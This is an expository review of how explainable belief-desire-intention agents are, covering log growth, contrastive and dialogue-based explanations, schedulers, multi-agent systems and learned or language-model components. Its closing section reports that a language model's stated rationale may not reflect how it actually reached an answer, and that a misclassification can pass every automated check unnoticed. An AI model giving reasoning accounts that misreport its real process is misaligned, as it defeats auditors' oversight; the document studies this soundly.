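A single run is also fairly short. The longest possible run contains 62 attempted actions in the 21-goal tree and 363 in the 91-goal tree. The larger tree has more than 10⁹⁴ times as many successful runs as the smaller one, but its longest run is only about six times as long. If someone kept a log, 45 yes-or-no facts about which plans the agent chose and which actions failed would be enough to identify one run among the smaller tree's 25 trillion. A single run is therefore manageable even when the whole tree is not, as with a path through one of Lipton's decision trees.

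The amount someone has to examine therefore depends on the question. For the 21-goal agent:

| Question | What someone must examine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it do that? | one run | at most 62 attempted actions |
| Does every branch work at least once? | enough runs to take each branch | 141 runs |
| Does it behave correctly in every possible run? | every run, if they check by testing | about 25 trillion runs |

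The path counts are evidence that testing every path is infeasible, but not that a particular action would be hard to explain, provided there is a log and the explanation is short enough to read.

Questions about what the agent could have done instead fall somewhere in between. A foil should ideally be something the agent could really have done, but Winikoff notes that checking this would require searching the possible traces, which are again numerous. The program avoids that search by looking for foils in the structure of the tree rather than in its traces.

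*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) formalizes the distinction. It defines a class of models as more *locally* interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if explaining one decision is a strictly easier computational problem than explaining the whole model. BDI agents plausibly fit this definition, but the path counts alone can't prove it, because a large number of runs does not always make a question hard. For example, the hand calculation above counted 2,946 runs in four steps without listing any of them.

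Sometimes one can answer a question about every run by reading a single plan. Only Plan A of the go-home agent includes catching a train, and it first checks that the train is on time, so the agent will never catch a train without checking, however often it fails and retries.

A very simple program can allow a huge number of runs. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's own examples, a goal has two plans. One plan performs an action and then adopts the same goal again, and the other performs a different action and stops. Most people could understand this program in a few seconds, yet it allows about 38 trillion successful runs of up to 62 actions. The argument from size is most convincing when an agent has many plans that affect one another through shared beliefs, as in the Daimler prototype, because reading one plan then reveals little about the others.

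Prediction still matters a great deal to anyone who has to approve an agent before it acts. A regulator can ask why an agent turned every traffic signal green only after it has done so, and a good explanation of one safe run doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe. Winikoff and Cranefield saw some promise in model checking, in which a program proves properties of many runs at once instead of testing each one, but in 2014 it worked only on quite small agent systems.

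Explanations can at least help engineers learn more from the tests they do run. *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) defines "why?" and "why not?" questions, and their answers, for AgentSpeak programs. The idea came from Ko and Myers, whose tool for answering such questions had greatly improved programmers' debugging in Java and the teaching language Alice. An engineer who sees the agent leave its bicycle in town could ask why it took the bus, and might find a fault that also affects many untested runs.

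For the behaviour that remains unchecked, Winikoff and Cranefield suggest treating agents somewhat like pilots and surgeons. Pilots and surgeons are trained and examined, but no one can guarantee what they will do in every situation. Where a mistake could be disastrous, there is an added safeguard, such as a co-pilot.

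## How beliefs, logs and explanations grow, and whether they can be shortened

Explaining why an agent did something does not require considering the trillions of other runs that were possible, but even one decision can involve a lot of data if the agent tracks thousands of objects and works all day. Those who consider BDI agents explainable expect a program to pick out the few reasons that matter, while sceptics expect the number of relevant reasons to grow too. The agent's beliefs, the number of ways its plans match those beliefs, and the log of what happened all grow.

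### Beliefs and plan instances

Suppose an agent at a depot has 100 parcels to deliver and 20 vans. It stores the size, destination and deadline of each parcel, and the position, free space and battery charge of each van, which makes 360 facts. It also has a rule that a van suits a parcel if the parcel fits and the van has enough charge to reach the destination. With this rule, the agent can infer up to 2,000 further beliefs, one for each pair of parcel and van, such as "van 7 suits parcel 37". With twice as many parcels and vans, the stored facts would double to 720, but the agent could infer up to 8,000 further beliefs, four times as many as before.

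Having more beliefs doesn't by itself make any one of them harder to explain. "Van 7 suits parcel 37" depends on the rule and a few facts about that van and that parcel, whether the depot has 20 vans or 2,000. The explanation gets longer when the agent reaches the belief through more steps of inference. If the agent works out the charge a van needs from its route, and the route from reports of closed roads, someone who doubts that van 7 is suitable may have to check both steps.

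Choices are a bigger problem. The depot's programmer needs to write only one plan, "send parcel P in van V", with the condition that the parcel is waiting and the van is available and suits it. P and V are variables, which the agent replaces with a particular parcel and a particular van. Each combination that meets the condition is an instance of the plan. If any van can take any parcel, this one plan has 100 × 20 = 2,000 instances. When the agent sends parcel 37 in van 7, a full account of its choice has to deal with the 1,999 instances it rejected:

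| Rejected instances | Number |
|---|---|
| Parcel 37 in a different van | 19 |
| A different parcel in van 7 | 99 |
| A different parcel in a different van | 1,881 |

Under Winikoff's rules, each of these would add a factor to the explanation, either a failed condition or a preference. At five seconds per factor, reading them all would take almost three hours.

A person could often give a much shorter answer. If the agent always sends the parcel with the earliest deadline in the van with the most charge, then "parcel 37 was the most urgent and van 7 had the most charge" accounts for all 1,999 rejections. Checking this means comparing 100 deadlines and 20 charge levels. If 15 of the vans are out on the road, that one fact rules out 1,500 instances. Winikoff's rules don't produce sentences like these, because each factor concerns one condition or one pair of options. Another program would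 have to find a general statement that covers many factors.

That statement also has to match how the agent chose. If the agent takes the first match it finds, it didn't choose parcel 37 for its urgency, even if that parcel was the most urgent. The order of the plans in the program doesn't explain the choice either, since all 2,000 instances come from the same plan. The faithful explanation is that the agent found this pair first, which is short but unlikely to satisfy a customer whose parcel is still waiting.

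### How fast a log grows

Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, measured how logs grew for four agents written in GOAL. The agents controlled characters in Unreal Tournament 3, a fast-moving combat game. The researchers compared several kinds of log over one-minute runs and counted the reasoning cycles the agents completed, to see how much logging slowed the agents.

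| What the log records | Storage per agent per minute | Cycles completed by all four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 3,256 |
| Incoming events, such as sensor readings and messages | 2 MB | 3,266 |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 4 MB | 2,974 |
| The same, plus the place in the program code | 5–6 MB | 2,937 |
| The agent's full state at each step | about 390 MB | 316 |

Recording the full state is impractical because it cut the amount of reasoning the agents did by about 90%. Recording changes slowed them by only about 10%, and a program could rewind a whole one-minute run in half a second.

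The change logs grew in proportion to time, reaching about 50 MB per agent after ten minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would produce about 2.4 GB per agent, which fits easily on an ordinary disk. Logging full states over the same shift would take nearly 190 GB.

Without a log, an engineer might try to reproduce the behaviour by running the agents again. Koeman and colleagues tested this on student programs that controlled robots in a simulated world of coloured blocks. For programs with three agents, reproducing all the previously seen failures took 11 runs on average, and up to 300 in a few cases. The programs failed in the same ways with logging switched on, so at least in this setting, logging did not change the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

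The log is therefore manageable to store, but too long to read. The agents in the combat game generated about 100 events a second, or 360,000 an hour. An engineer also cannot safely read only the last few minutes, because an earlier study by the same group found that the most common failure was an agent not selecting the right action, and that the cause usually lay in a much earlier state.

To help engineers search the log, the researchers display it as a table with a row for each type of belief, goal or action and a column for each step. In one example, an agent had the goal of holding a block and reached it, but never picked it up. The engineer filtered the log for the moments when the agent had that goal and believed it was at the block, then stepped through the program from there and found that the fault was caused by decision rules in the wrong order. This took far less reading than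 going through the whole log, but the engineer had to know what to search for.

### From a log to a chain of reasons

Koeman and colleagues built a "why did you do that?" button that selects events from the log automatically, for people who can't search it themselves. To explain an action, it first finds the most recent decision to adopt a plan containing that action, then the condition that made the plan usable and the event that triggered it. It gives no further reasons unless the user clicks on one of these. For example, someone who learns why a rescue robot lifted some rubble can click to find out why the robot believed it was in that location.

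This removes a lot of detail. The log of one practice program uses six entries just to record that the robot adopted the goal of holding rubble. Unlike Winikoff's debugging method, the button also leaves out that the earlier steps of a plan succeeded, because its designers think end users rarely want to hear it. The length of the answer depends on how many links the user follows, so hours of unrelated events between links do not make it longer.

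However, the answer is short partly because it leaves out the options the agent didn't take. The button was built for Gwendolen, an agent language, and its log records every successful test of a plan's condition. If all 2,000 instances at the depot passed, one decision could add 2,000 entries. The answer would mention only the chosen instance, so it would explain why the agent could send parcel 37 in van 7, but not why it chose that instance over the other 1,999. Koeman and colleagues left "why not?" questions for later work.

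### How much a named alternative saves

Contrastive explanations do address the rejected options, and Winikoff used a simulation to measure how much shorter they are than full ones. The simulation worked as follows:

1. It generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees with at least 20 nodes each. They were up to five levels deep, with two to five children below each goal.
2. For each action in a tree, it generated a run that included the action. It set the conditions to fit that run and chose the rest at random.
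3. For each possible foil, it counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive one.

The size of the trees was based on a 22-node tree for making pancakes that Broekens and colleagues had used. As full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed about the same, so the difference in length kept growing.

The contrastive filter drops the preconditions of earlier actions and most of what lies above the point in the tree where the action and the foil separate. A longer history, or a taller tree above that point, should therefore add little to the answer.

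Winikoff also tested two example trees from the Intention Progression Competition, a contest for agent programs. One controls an elevator and the other handles logistics. Contrastive explanations were substantially shorter for these too, although the reduction varied between questions. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend entirely on how the random trees were generated.

But we can learn little from the simulation about an agent with thousands of options at a single choice, because no goal in the random trees had more than five options. Winikoff notes that the length of a contrastive explanation is easy to calculate for the very regular trees used in some earlier research: one factor for each rejected option at the nearest choice, plus one desire and two conditions. Five options give 4 + 3 = 7 factors, and the depot's 2,000 instances would give 1,999 + 3 = 2,002. Asking "why van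 7 instead of van 12?" would not shorten the explanation, because the filter keeps every option at the choice where the two paths separate.

Two changes would shorten this answer. The programmer could split the decision in two, so that the agent first chooses a parcel and then a van for it. A full explanation would then cover 99 + 19 = 118 rejected options, and the question about van 12 would involve only the 19 other vans. But this might change the agent's behaviour, because it would commit to a parcel before comparing vans. The programmer could also use a stricter filter that keeps only the option the person asked about. That would reduce the 19 to one, but the answer would no longer show that van 3 was a better choice than either.

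The simulation also counts factors without measuring how hard they are to understand. One complicated condition could take longer to follow than five simple ones. The simulation weights every possible foil equally, although people are much more likely to ask about some foils than others.

Shortening an explanation this way is useful only if the foil is the alternative the person has in mind. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula once the first side is ready. The program compared this with flipping the pancake by throwing it in the air, and produced the answer "I did this because I have a spatula". The filter removed the fact that the first side was ready because both methods require it. The answer would therefore not help someone who wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting. Winikoff recommends letting people state the foil themselves.

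### Finding the point of disagreement

People don't always know which alternative to name and may only know that the agent's behaviour doesn't fit their picture of the situation. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, propose a method for finding where the person's picture differs from the agent's. They note that understanding why a BDI system acted as it did "is difficult", because it means working through plans and subplans while tracking the agent's changing state. In a longer paper with the same title, Dennis and Oren (2022) add that low-level plans can be about as hard to follow as programs in other languages. When people explain things to each other, they skip what the listener already knows, and the listener asks about the rest.

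In their method, the person and the agent each have a version of the run: what the agent perceived, what it believed, which plans it had and what it did. They reveal these versions a little at a time. The conversation begins with the question of why the agent did or didn't perform an action. Questions about an action are answered with the plan that produced it, and questions about a plan with the beliefs that made it usable. A belief comes either from the agent's perceptions or from an earlier plan, which can be questioned in turn.

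The main example is a Mars rover that has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint. A person asks why it didn't make the second move at step 17, and the rover asks why the person expected it to. The person names the plan for the second move. When the rover asks why that plan should have applied, the person gives three reasons: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the next location, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two, but at step 15 it had stopped believing that the terrain was safe. When the person asks why, it says it perceived the change at that step. The conversation ends there because an observation comes from outside the program, and the method cannot trace it further.

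The rover and the person need 12 messages to find a reason that fits in one sentence, but the rover didn't have to know in advance which of the three beliefs the person had wrong. The same approach would help at the depot. If someone expected parcel 12 to leave first, the conversation would be about the plan for parcel 12 and the plan the agent chose. It could leave out the other 1,998 instances because nobody expected the agent to choose them.

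Dennis and Oren prove that every such conversation ends, because the questions move back in time until they reach the start of the run. They also prove that if the two versions disagree about an action, some conversation will reach a difference in plans, priorities or observations that accounts for it. The maximum length of a conversation is proportional to the number of plans times the number of conditions per plan times the number of time steps. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it's a loose limit. Their simplified agent language has no variables, so each parcel and van would need a separate plan. With 2,000 plans, three conditions each and 1,000 steps, the product is six million.

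Conversations can be much shorter if both sides ask "why?" only about things they disagree with. The 2022 paper sets out this strategy because many conversations digressed needlessly without it. Dennis and Oren say they chose their compact examples from a large number of generated conversations because the examples made intuitive sense. Both sides were programs, and the researchers had not yet tested the method with people.

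People would find it harder than the programs did, because the method assumes that both sides apply the agent's rules correctly and forget nothing, while a real user may remember only part of what happened. The method also may not tell the user what they got wrong. In a second example, a robot inspects storage barrels instead of a wall. The person believes that the wall has priority, but the robot's program gives the two tasks equal priority. The conversation ends when the person states this belief. The robot can then identify the mistake, but telling the person would require a further step, which Dennis and Oren leave out and expect to be easy.

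This kind of dialogue finds differences between two accounts, so it will not reveal a mistake that both share. If the rover's sensor had missed a patch of soft sand and the person also believed the ground was firm, the dialogue would find no difference between their accounts, and the rover would drive into the sand.

### What a short answer leaves out

Shortening an explanation can remove the reason that mattered, even when every statement in it is true. Another of Winikoff's examples is a search-and-rescue drone that has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies to a charging station instead. The full explanation includes that its battery is low and that it is not yet at the station. The contrastive version explains why the drone didn't charge straight away, and gives only one reason, that it had not reached the station. This is a good answer for someone who knows the battery is low and wonders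 why the drone isn't charging yet, but it wouldn't tell the rescuer why the drone left, because it omits the low battery.

One safeguard would be to test each omitted fact as Johnson's Debrief did, by changing it and rerunning the decision. If a full battery would have kept the drone with the rescuer, the program should mention the battery. At the depot, though, this test would keep the deadlines of all 99 other parcels, because any of them would have gone first if its deadline had been early enough. Someone would still have to decide which of the facts that pass the test to mention.

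Researchers face a related tradeoff when they explain an agent whose program they cannot inspect. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation's reliability (whether it is factually correct) and its interpretability (how much of the agent's behaviour it lets someone understand) "tend to be in conflict". The most reliable explanation might be a detailed breakdown of the code, and the most interpretable one a simplified description that could mislead.

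Their method makes the tradeoff explicit. They watch an agent many times and record how often each action and change of situation occurs. A person then suggests a goal the agent might have, such as serving soup in a cooking game. A program uses the records to calculate the probability that the agent will achieve that goal from its current situation. It attributes the intention to the agent only if this probability reaches a threshold the user chooses.

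Suppose an agent spends 50% of its time in situations where it has a 90% chance of going on to serve soup, 30% where the chance is 60%, and 20% where it is 20%. These invented figures give the following results:

| Threshold | Share of the time when the program attributes the intention | Average chance that the agent then serves soup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 79% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |

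The first column of results measures interpretability and the second measures reliability. With a low threshold, the program can explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of its explanations are wrong. In one case from the cooking game, an agent holding a dish stood in front of a finished pot of soup. The calculated probability that the agent would serve the soup was 50.5%, so with a threshold of 50%, the program reported that the agent intended to serve it. Almost half the time, the agent gave up and left the serving to its partner.

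A BDI agent avoids this problem because it stores its intentions, so nobody has to guess them from its behaviour. A program can shorten the agent's explanation without making any statement in it less likely to be true. But as a result, nothing in the shortened explanation shows that something important is missing. For example, each fact in the answer about the charging station would match the log.

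Designers have tried several ways of deciding what to leave out of an explanation. Luckcuck and colleagues, in their design for robots in hazardous places, suggest that the agent might give a shorter answer when time is short. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues consider a person supervising many delivery drones, where the main limit is how much information the person can take in. Each drone gives its explanations a priority, and an assistant program passes on only those above a threshold set by the operator. This filter could withhold a low-priority message that is later needed to explain an accident.

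*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a simulated household robot, built in Jason, that explains only surprising actions. The robot checks each upcoming event against a stored list of expected behaviour. If the event isn't on the list, the robot explains itself using the context conditions from the different levels of its current plan, along with relevant later actions. This avoids constant obvious remarks, but the list is fixed in advance, so the robot may not explain something its owner sees every day, even if it surprises a visitor.

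Shortening an explanation is safer if the full version remains available. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes this approach for AI agents more generally. Its method turns the log into a structured, step-by-step report, then writes a short account for the user from that report. Human and AI judges rated these accounts as more faithful and more complete than those a language model wrote directly from the log. If the drone's short answer came with such a report, the rescuer could look up the low battery, but they would first have to suspect that the short answer had left something out.

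## When decisions depend on scheduling, other agents or learned components

The search-and-rescue drone's short answer omitted its low battery, but the battery was in its log, so a better filter could have found it. BDI agents were regarded as explainable on the premise that their stored beliefs, goals and plans produce their actions. This is a fair description of an agent that pursues one goal at a time with hand-written plans. But many agents work on several goals at once, depend on what other agents do, or use a neural network for part of the job. Some of the causes of their actions then lie outside their stored beliefs, goals and plans, so a better filter can't find them.

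### Several intentions at once

When a BDI agent has several intentions in progress, a part of its interpreter called the scheduler decides which one advances next. Suppose an office robot has two jobs. To bring Ann a book, it first goes to the shelf and picks up the book. To water a plant, it first goes to the sink and fills a can. The robot has to do each job's steps in order but can switch between the jobs, so these four steps have six possible orders.

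The general formula covers two sequences of l steps each, which together fill 2l places. Choosing which l places go to the first sequence fixes the whole order, because the steps within a sequence can't swap. The number of ways to choose is

(2l)!/(l! l!),

where l! means l × (l − 1) × … × 1. Winikoff and Cranefield give this formula for a plan that pursues two subgoals in parallel. With l = 2, it gives 24/(2 × 2) = 6, as for the robot. With l = 10, it gives 184,756. A third sequence of ten steps would raise the number to about 5.6 trillion.

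The order of the steps matters here because the two jobs affect each other. If the robot goes to the shelf and the scheduler then sends it to the sink, its attempt to pick up the book fails because the book is across the room. Only two of the six orders work, those in which the robot finishes one job before starting the other.

The robot's goals only partly explain why it failed to pick up the book. Ann's request explains why it tried, and the plant explains why it was at the sink, but neither explains why it went to the sink between the two steps of the book job. Each goal's plan only requires its own steps to happen in order, and all six orders meet that requirement. The robot went to the sink at that point because of the scheduler's rule, which might simply be to alternate between jobs.

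AgentSpeaX, which computes reasons from a trace, can explain why an agent chose one plan over another for the same event. But Winikoff and colleagues give it no factor to explain why the agent advanced one intention before another. AgentSpeaX also leaves out preconditions that an earlier step ensured, which is less safe when the agent is pursuing several intentions. For example, it omits "I was at the shelf" from an explanation if the robot had already walked there, but the robot may have left again to do a second job. AgentSpeaX can allow for this only if the record includes effects that undo earlier ones.

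A programmer could log the scheduler's choices too, but the explanation would only be as good as the rule behind them. "It was the plant's turn" is faithful but not very satisfying. "The plant needed water by noon and Ann needed the book by three" is better, but it requires a scheduler that takes deadlines into account. Alzetta and colleagues point out that most agent platforms do not use deadlines or computing times to choose the next task. Designers often neglect priorities as well, because they assume the agent will eventually reach all its goals.

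Alzetta and colleagues propose giving BDI agents the kind of scheduler that real-time systems use, such as one that always runs the task with the earliest deadline. Such an agent could explain that it switched plans because it no longer had time to finish the first one safely. They say the earliest-deadline rule works only for tasks that recur regularly, so the agent would need another mechanism to reserve time for irregular ones, such as exchanging messages. Producing an explanation also takes time, so they want the agent to give at least a basic reason and add detail if it can. They offer a roadmap and have not yet built such an agent.

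Scheduling can also depend on an agent's temperament and emotional state, as well as on deadlines and goals. *VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) gives video-game characters "propensities" such as these, which affect the selection of both plans and intentions. A character's actions can change some of these propensities. To explain why a guard chased a thief before raising the alarm, a program might therefore need a record of the guard's mood at that moment.

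Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, knows of no method that answers questions about how an agent reasons over several intentions. In one of Montese's examples, a self-driving car brakes sharply while changing lanes because another car cuts in. A good answer would be that the car had expected to both change lanes and stay safe, and put safety first when it could no longer do both. The paper's method, still under development, is meant to infer such priorities from behaviour. It compares the probability that an agent will achieve a goal with the highest probability possible if every action were directed toward that goal. If the car could have a 90% chance of completing the lane change but acts in a way that leaves only a 20% chance, it is probably putting something else first. A BDI agent could instead store its priorities and report them, but only if its designer gave it some.

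### Outcomes that no single agent chose

With several agents, the reason for an outcome may not be in any one agent's data. In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues use the example of Giacomo, who wants to build a house. Software agents representing building companies bid for each task in an electronic auction. Suppose company A asks €9,000 to lay the floors and company E asks €8,000. Each agent's beliefs and goals can explain its own bid, but neither agent decided that A should lose. A loses because of the two bids and the rule of the auction, which is a shared object with no beliefs or goals.

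Yan and colleagues therefore argue that an explainer has to cover not just the individual agents but also the shared environment, the organisation and the interactions among them. In the house example, company E takes on the role of bricklayer because winning the auction counts as accepting it. Under one of the organisation's norms, its duty to lay the floors begins only once the site is ready. The platform they use represents auctions, roles and norms explicitly, so a program can log them much as it logs an agent's plans. The causes here are still readable symbols, which favours the optimistic view, but someone who reads only the agents' beliefs and goals will miss them. Yan and colleagues know of no earlier work that explains these other parts.

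Agents also rely on what other agents tell them, so an explanation may have to pass from one agent to the next. Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, survey the research and find that it mostly concerns explanations for people. They identify five things agents would need to do to explain themselves to each other and propose a mechanism for each. They also built a simple prototype in ASTRA, an agent language based on AgentSpeak(L).

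| What the agents have to do | Proposed mechanism | In the prototype? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | a protocol for exchanging requests and answers | no |
| Collect reasons | automatic logging, plus entries that the programmer adds | yes |
| Store them | identifiers for beliefs, plans and other items, and ways to inspect them | yes |
| Build an answer | adjustable rules for retrieving and combining the stored reasons | yes |
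| Communicate it | a representation that both agents can interpret | no |

The prototype covers what happens inside one agent. The two missing mechanisms are the ones that would connect it to another.

A follow-up paper by Beaumont, Yan and Collier, *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, works through an example of what that connection would involve. Car A, which runs on Jason, brakes for a pedestrian. Car B, which runs on ASTRA, hasn't detected the pedestrian and asks why. Car A finds the braking in its log and follows the links back:

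1. It braked because it had an intention to slow down.
2. It had that intention because it had adopted the goal of slowing down.
3. It had adopted that goal because it believed there was a pedestrian at the crosswalk.

It then translates these entries from Jason's terms into beliefs, goals and intentions, which ASTRA agents also have, and sends them. Car B can compare the reason with its own plans and perhaps brake too. The researchers have not yet built this exchange.

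The cars must also use "pedestrian at crosswalk" in the same sense, so they need a shared vocabulary for the road as well as one for agents. Very different agents, such as a BDI agent and one built on a language model, may share only very general terms. The proposed top level has four: constraints, "whats", "hows" and wishes. Beliefs and intentions both count as "whats", so a message that used only these terms would not distinguish a car's beliefs from its intentions. Beaumont and colleagues recognise that translating between levels could lose or distort information.

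A longer chain would be harder still to explain. Suppose Car A did not detect the pedestrian itself but received the information from a roadside unit. Jason labels each belief with its source, so Car A can identify the unit. The explanation can continue only if the unit kept its own log, can match Car A's question to the message it sent, and is allowed to answer. If another company owns the unit, that company may not allow it to answer.

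AgentSpeaX's messages for asking and answering "why?" would supply part of the protocol, but each question has to give the time of the action, which AgentSpeaX counts in steps of one agent's own trace. Step 40 for Car A might be step 900 for the roadside unit, so the agents would also need a way to line up their records. AgentSpeaX also does not yet fully handle plans triggered by a new belief or messages sent between agents, and these are how one agent's reasons become another's.

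Even a complete chain of this kind eventually reaches a sensor. If a neural network turns the sensor's readings into beliefs, the explanation stops at the network, which has no beliefs or plans to report.

### What each kind of learned component hides

A learned component can supply an agent's beliefs, choose among its plans or write new ones. Each of these uses makes the agent harder to explain by obscuring a different part of the reason for its actions.

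| What the component does | What a log can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies beliefs, such as "obstacle ahead" | when the agent acquired the belief and what it did as a result | why this camera image led to that belief |
| Chooses among plans | which plans were available and which one the component chose | why it chose that one |
| Writes plans | the plan's conditions and steps, and whether they worked | why the plan has those conditions and steps |

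Luckcuck and colleagues limit the loss of transparency by restricting learned components to narrow tasks. In their design for hazardous environments, a neural network may classify images, but a BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as where the robot goes next. All the system's information goes to the agent and its explainer. Other components may communicate directly with each other only if the agent and explainer also receive the information.

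Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, it can answer that its sensors indicate an obstacle and that it is not supposed to collide with things. It could also show the operator a picture of the obstacle. The picture helps because the operator can check the belief without understanding the network. But if the obstacle is really a shadow, the picture reveals the mistake without explaining why the network made it.

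A missed obstacle is harder to explain, because the agent has no belief about it. The log of its decisions would look normal right up to the collision. The explainer in this design also stores raw sensor data, so an investigator could at least look for the obstacle afterwards.

Keeping the decisions in the BDI agent would also let a safety inspector ask "why can't you go to waypoint X?" before the rover moves. The agent would evaluate the instruction without carrying it out and might answer that X is too close to a storage drum. Luckcuck and colleagues also want to use software that proves properties of an agent's program, such as that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. Both checks cover what the agent does with its beliefs, not whether the beliefs are true. A rover with a faulty position sensor could believe it had arrived, and so satisfy that property, while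 in the wrong room. The architecture is still a proposal and has not been implemented, so it can't yet be tested.

A component that helps select plans affects the decision more directly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a system in which developers write plans in a restricted form of ordinary language. A learned model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply the condition for using a plan. Suppose the condition is "the road is clear" and the agent believes "no cars are visible". The model might treat the condition as met, which would be reasonable on a sunny day but dangerous in fog. Both sentences are easy to read, and a log could include the model's output, but the inference from the belief to the condition is hidden. An ordinary BDI agent would need a matching belief or a written rule connecting the two, and an engineer could object to the rule.

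The idea of learning when a plan applies predates language models. Agiollo and Omicini cite earlier work on learning these context conditions and on using genetic algorithms to replace failed plans. A person can inspect a learned condition if it is readable, such as "battery above 30%", but the reason for choosing 30% lies in the training data.

Language models now make it practical for agents to acquire whole plans in this way. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, extend AgentSpeak(L) so that an agent can have a language model generate plans while it runs. They set limits on what the model may generate, built a prototype, and assessed the quality of plans from several models. With this ability, the go-home agent might respond to a strike on both trains and buses by creating a plan to share a taxi, an option its programmer never considered.

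Winikoff and colleagues warn that such approaches make agents more adaptable but may weaken traceability, because generated plans "lack stable symbolic structure". The warning is fair, but it applies to some questions more than others. Once the taxi plan is in the library, the agent can record its condition and steps as it would for any other plan, and explain that it called a taxi to get home. Luckcuck and colleagues expect their design to work with newly learned plans too, as long as the agent and explainer can both read them.

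Explaining why the agent used a model-generated plan instead of another is difficult. AgentSpeaX compares the chosen plan with others for the same event, but the model may have generated only one. If the agent generates a new plan each time, it may also act differently in the same situation, and its beliefs and goals won't explain the change. Nobody has checked the generated plan or the names in it. A hand-written plan at least has an author who might remember why it includes a particular condition, such as a check for rain.

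### Language models as translators

A language model can also handle only the conversation and leave the decisions to the BDI agent. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025), in *ChatBDI*, describe this as giving a BDI agent a "language actuator" and a language model an "intentional brain". Their fuller account, *Let Me Talk to You!*, shows how to add this feature to existing Jason agents without changing their source code. A go-between program sends each agent new plans for sharing its vocabulary and reporting messages it can't handle.

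When a user types a message, the system translates it as follows:

1. The language model decides what sort of message it is, such as a statement, a question or a request for action.
2. The system compares the message with the terms the agent already uses, by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It picks the closest term. If none is close enough, it tells the user that it did not understand.
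4. The language model adapts that term to the message and produces a formal version for the agent.

For example, if a user mentions that someone has bid 255 euros for a Paris–Athens flight on 15 December, the agent receives a short entry listing the flight, date, cities and price. The agent adds the entry to its beliefs and then reasons as usual.

In this arrangement, the agent still decides using its own symbols, but the translator affects its input and output. The translator turns a user's statement into a belief and a request into a goal. If it mistook the news of a bid for an instruction to place one, the agent could spend someone's money, and its log would trace the reason to the user. Because the mistake would be the translator's, an investigator would need the original message as well as the agent's log.

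When a language model rewords an agent's message for the user, it can introduce errors even if the original message was correct. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that a system of this kind may distort the agent's intent and cannot guarantee control over what the model writes. When a user asks how the agent handles an event, the system retrieves the relevant plan and has the language model describe it. This explains what the agent is prepared to do, but to explain a past action, the model would need a record of that run. Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect AgentSpeaX to ChatBDI so that AgentSpeaX can work out the reasons for past actions and ChatBDI can put them into words.

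### What the explicit layer still records

Defenders of BDI agents can reply that even if a neural network makes some of the judgements, an explicit layer around it still records what the system decided and under which constraints. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that the agent's beliefs and goals explain its behaviour.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, a research agenda by Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), is a good test case. It concerns quality control in industries such as drug manufacturing, where companies must follow and document set procedures. Though the proposed systems are not BDI agents, they divide the work similarly. An explicit process model determines which activities are allowed at each point, and a language model carries them out.

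Suppose a factory finds contamination in a raw material, and the process model requires someone to classify its severity. A program prompts the language model to classify the problem as minor, major or critical, giving it a description of the problem, excerpts from the company's procedures and data on past classifications. The company must notify the regulator if the problem is critical. The program checks that the answer is one of the three categories and that the notification rule is satisfied. If either check fails, it sends the language model a description of the error and prompts it again.

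Rombach and colleagues divide an auditor's questions about such a decision into three, and the explicit layer answers two of them:

| The auditor's question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Why did the system do this activity at this point? | the process model and its current state |
| What evidence did the language model consider, and how did it reach its judgement? | the language model's account of its reasoning and the evidence it points to |
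| Did the decision satisfy the formal constraints? | the record of the checks |

The reply therefore holds for the order of the steps and the constraints. That is valuable because skipping an approval is itself a violation, and this design is meant to make it impossible. But suppose the model wrongly classifies dangerous contamination as minor. "Minor" is an allowed answer and doesn't require a notification, so every check passes and the regulator never hears about the contamination. The log is complete and accurate, and it would show that the company didn't notify the regulator because the problem was minor. That is faithful to the process but leaves out the model's misjudgement.

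The model made only one decision out of perhaps thirty recorded steps, but this helps little because the other steps depended on it. The rover's route may likewise depend on a single image. Stricter checks would catch more errors, but the most useful checks, such as whether a corrective action addresses the root cause of a problem, require judgement themselves. Rombach and colleagues regard this as unsolved and would send uncertain cases to a person. They have not yet shown that the whole approach is practical.

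An auditor could ask the language model to explain its classification, but the explanation would be weaker evidence than the process log. Rombach and colleagues call the log "faithful by construction", whereas a model's rationale is reconstructed afterwards and may not match the computation behind its answer. They cite a 2023 study of this problem by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A model can also answer without writing down any reasoning, which leaves the auditor even less to check.

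Montese doubts that language models can support reliable explanations in terms of purpose, because they learn to predict the next piece of text rather than the meaning of language. That argument is insufficient, because how a model was trained doesn't settle how it reaches a particular answer. But Montese's question of how much such a component reduces the reliability of an agent's explanations is a good one, and designers would have to test each design to answer it.

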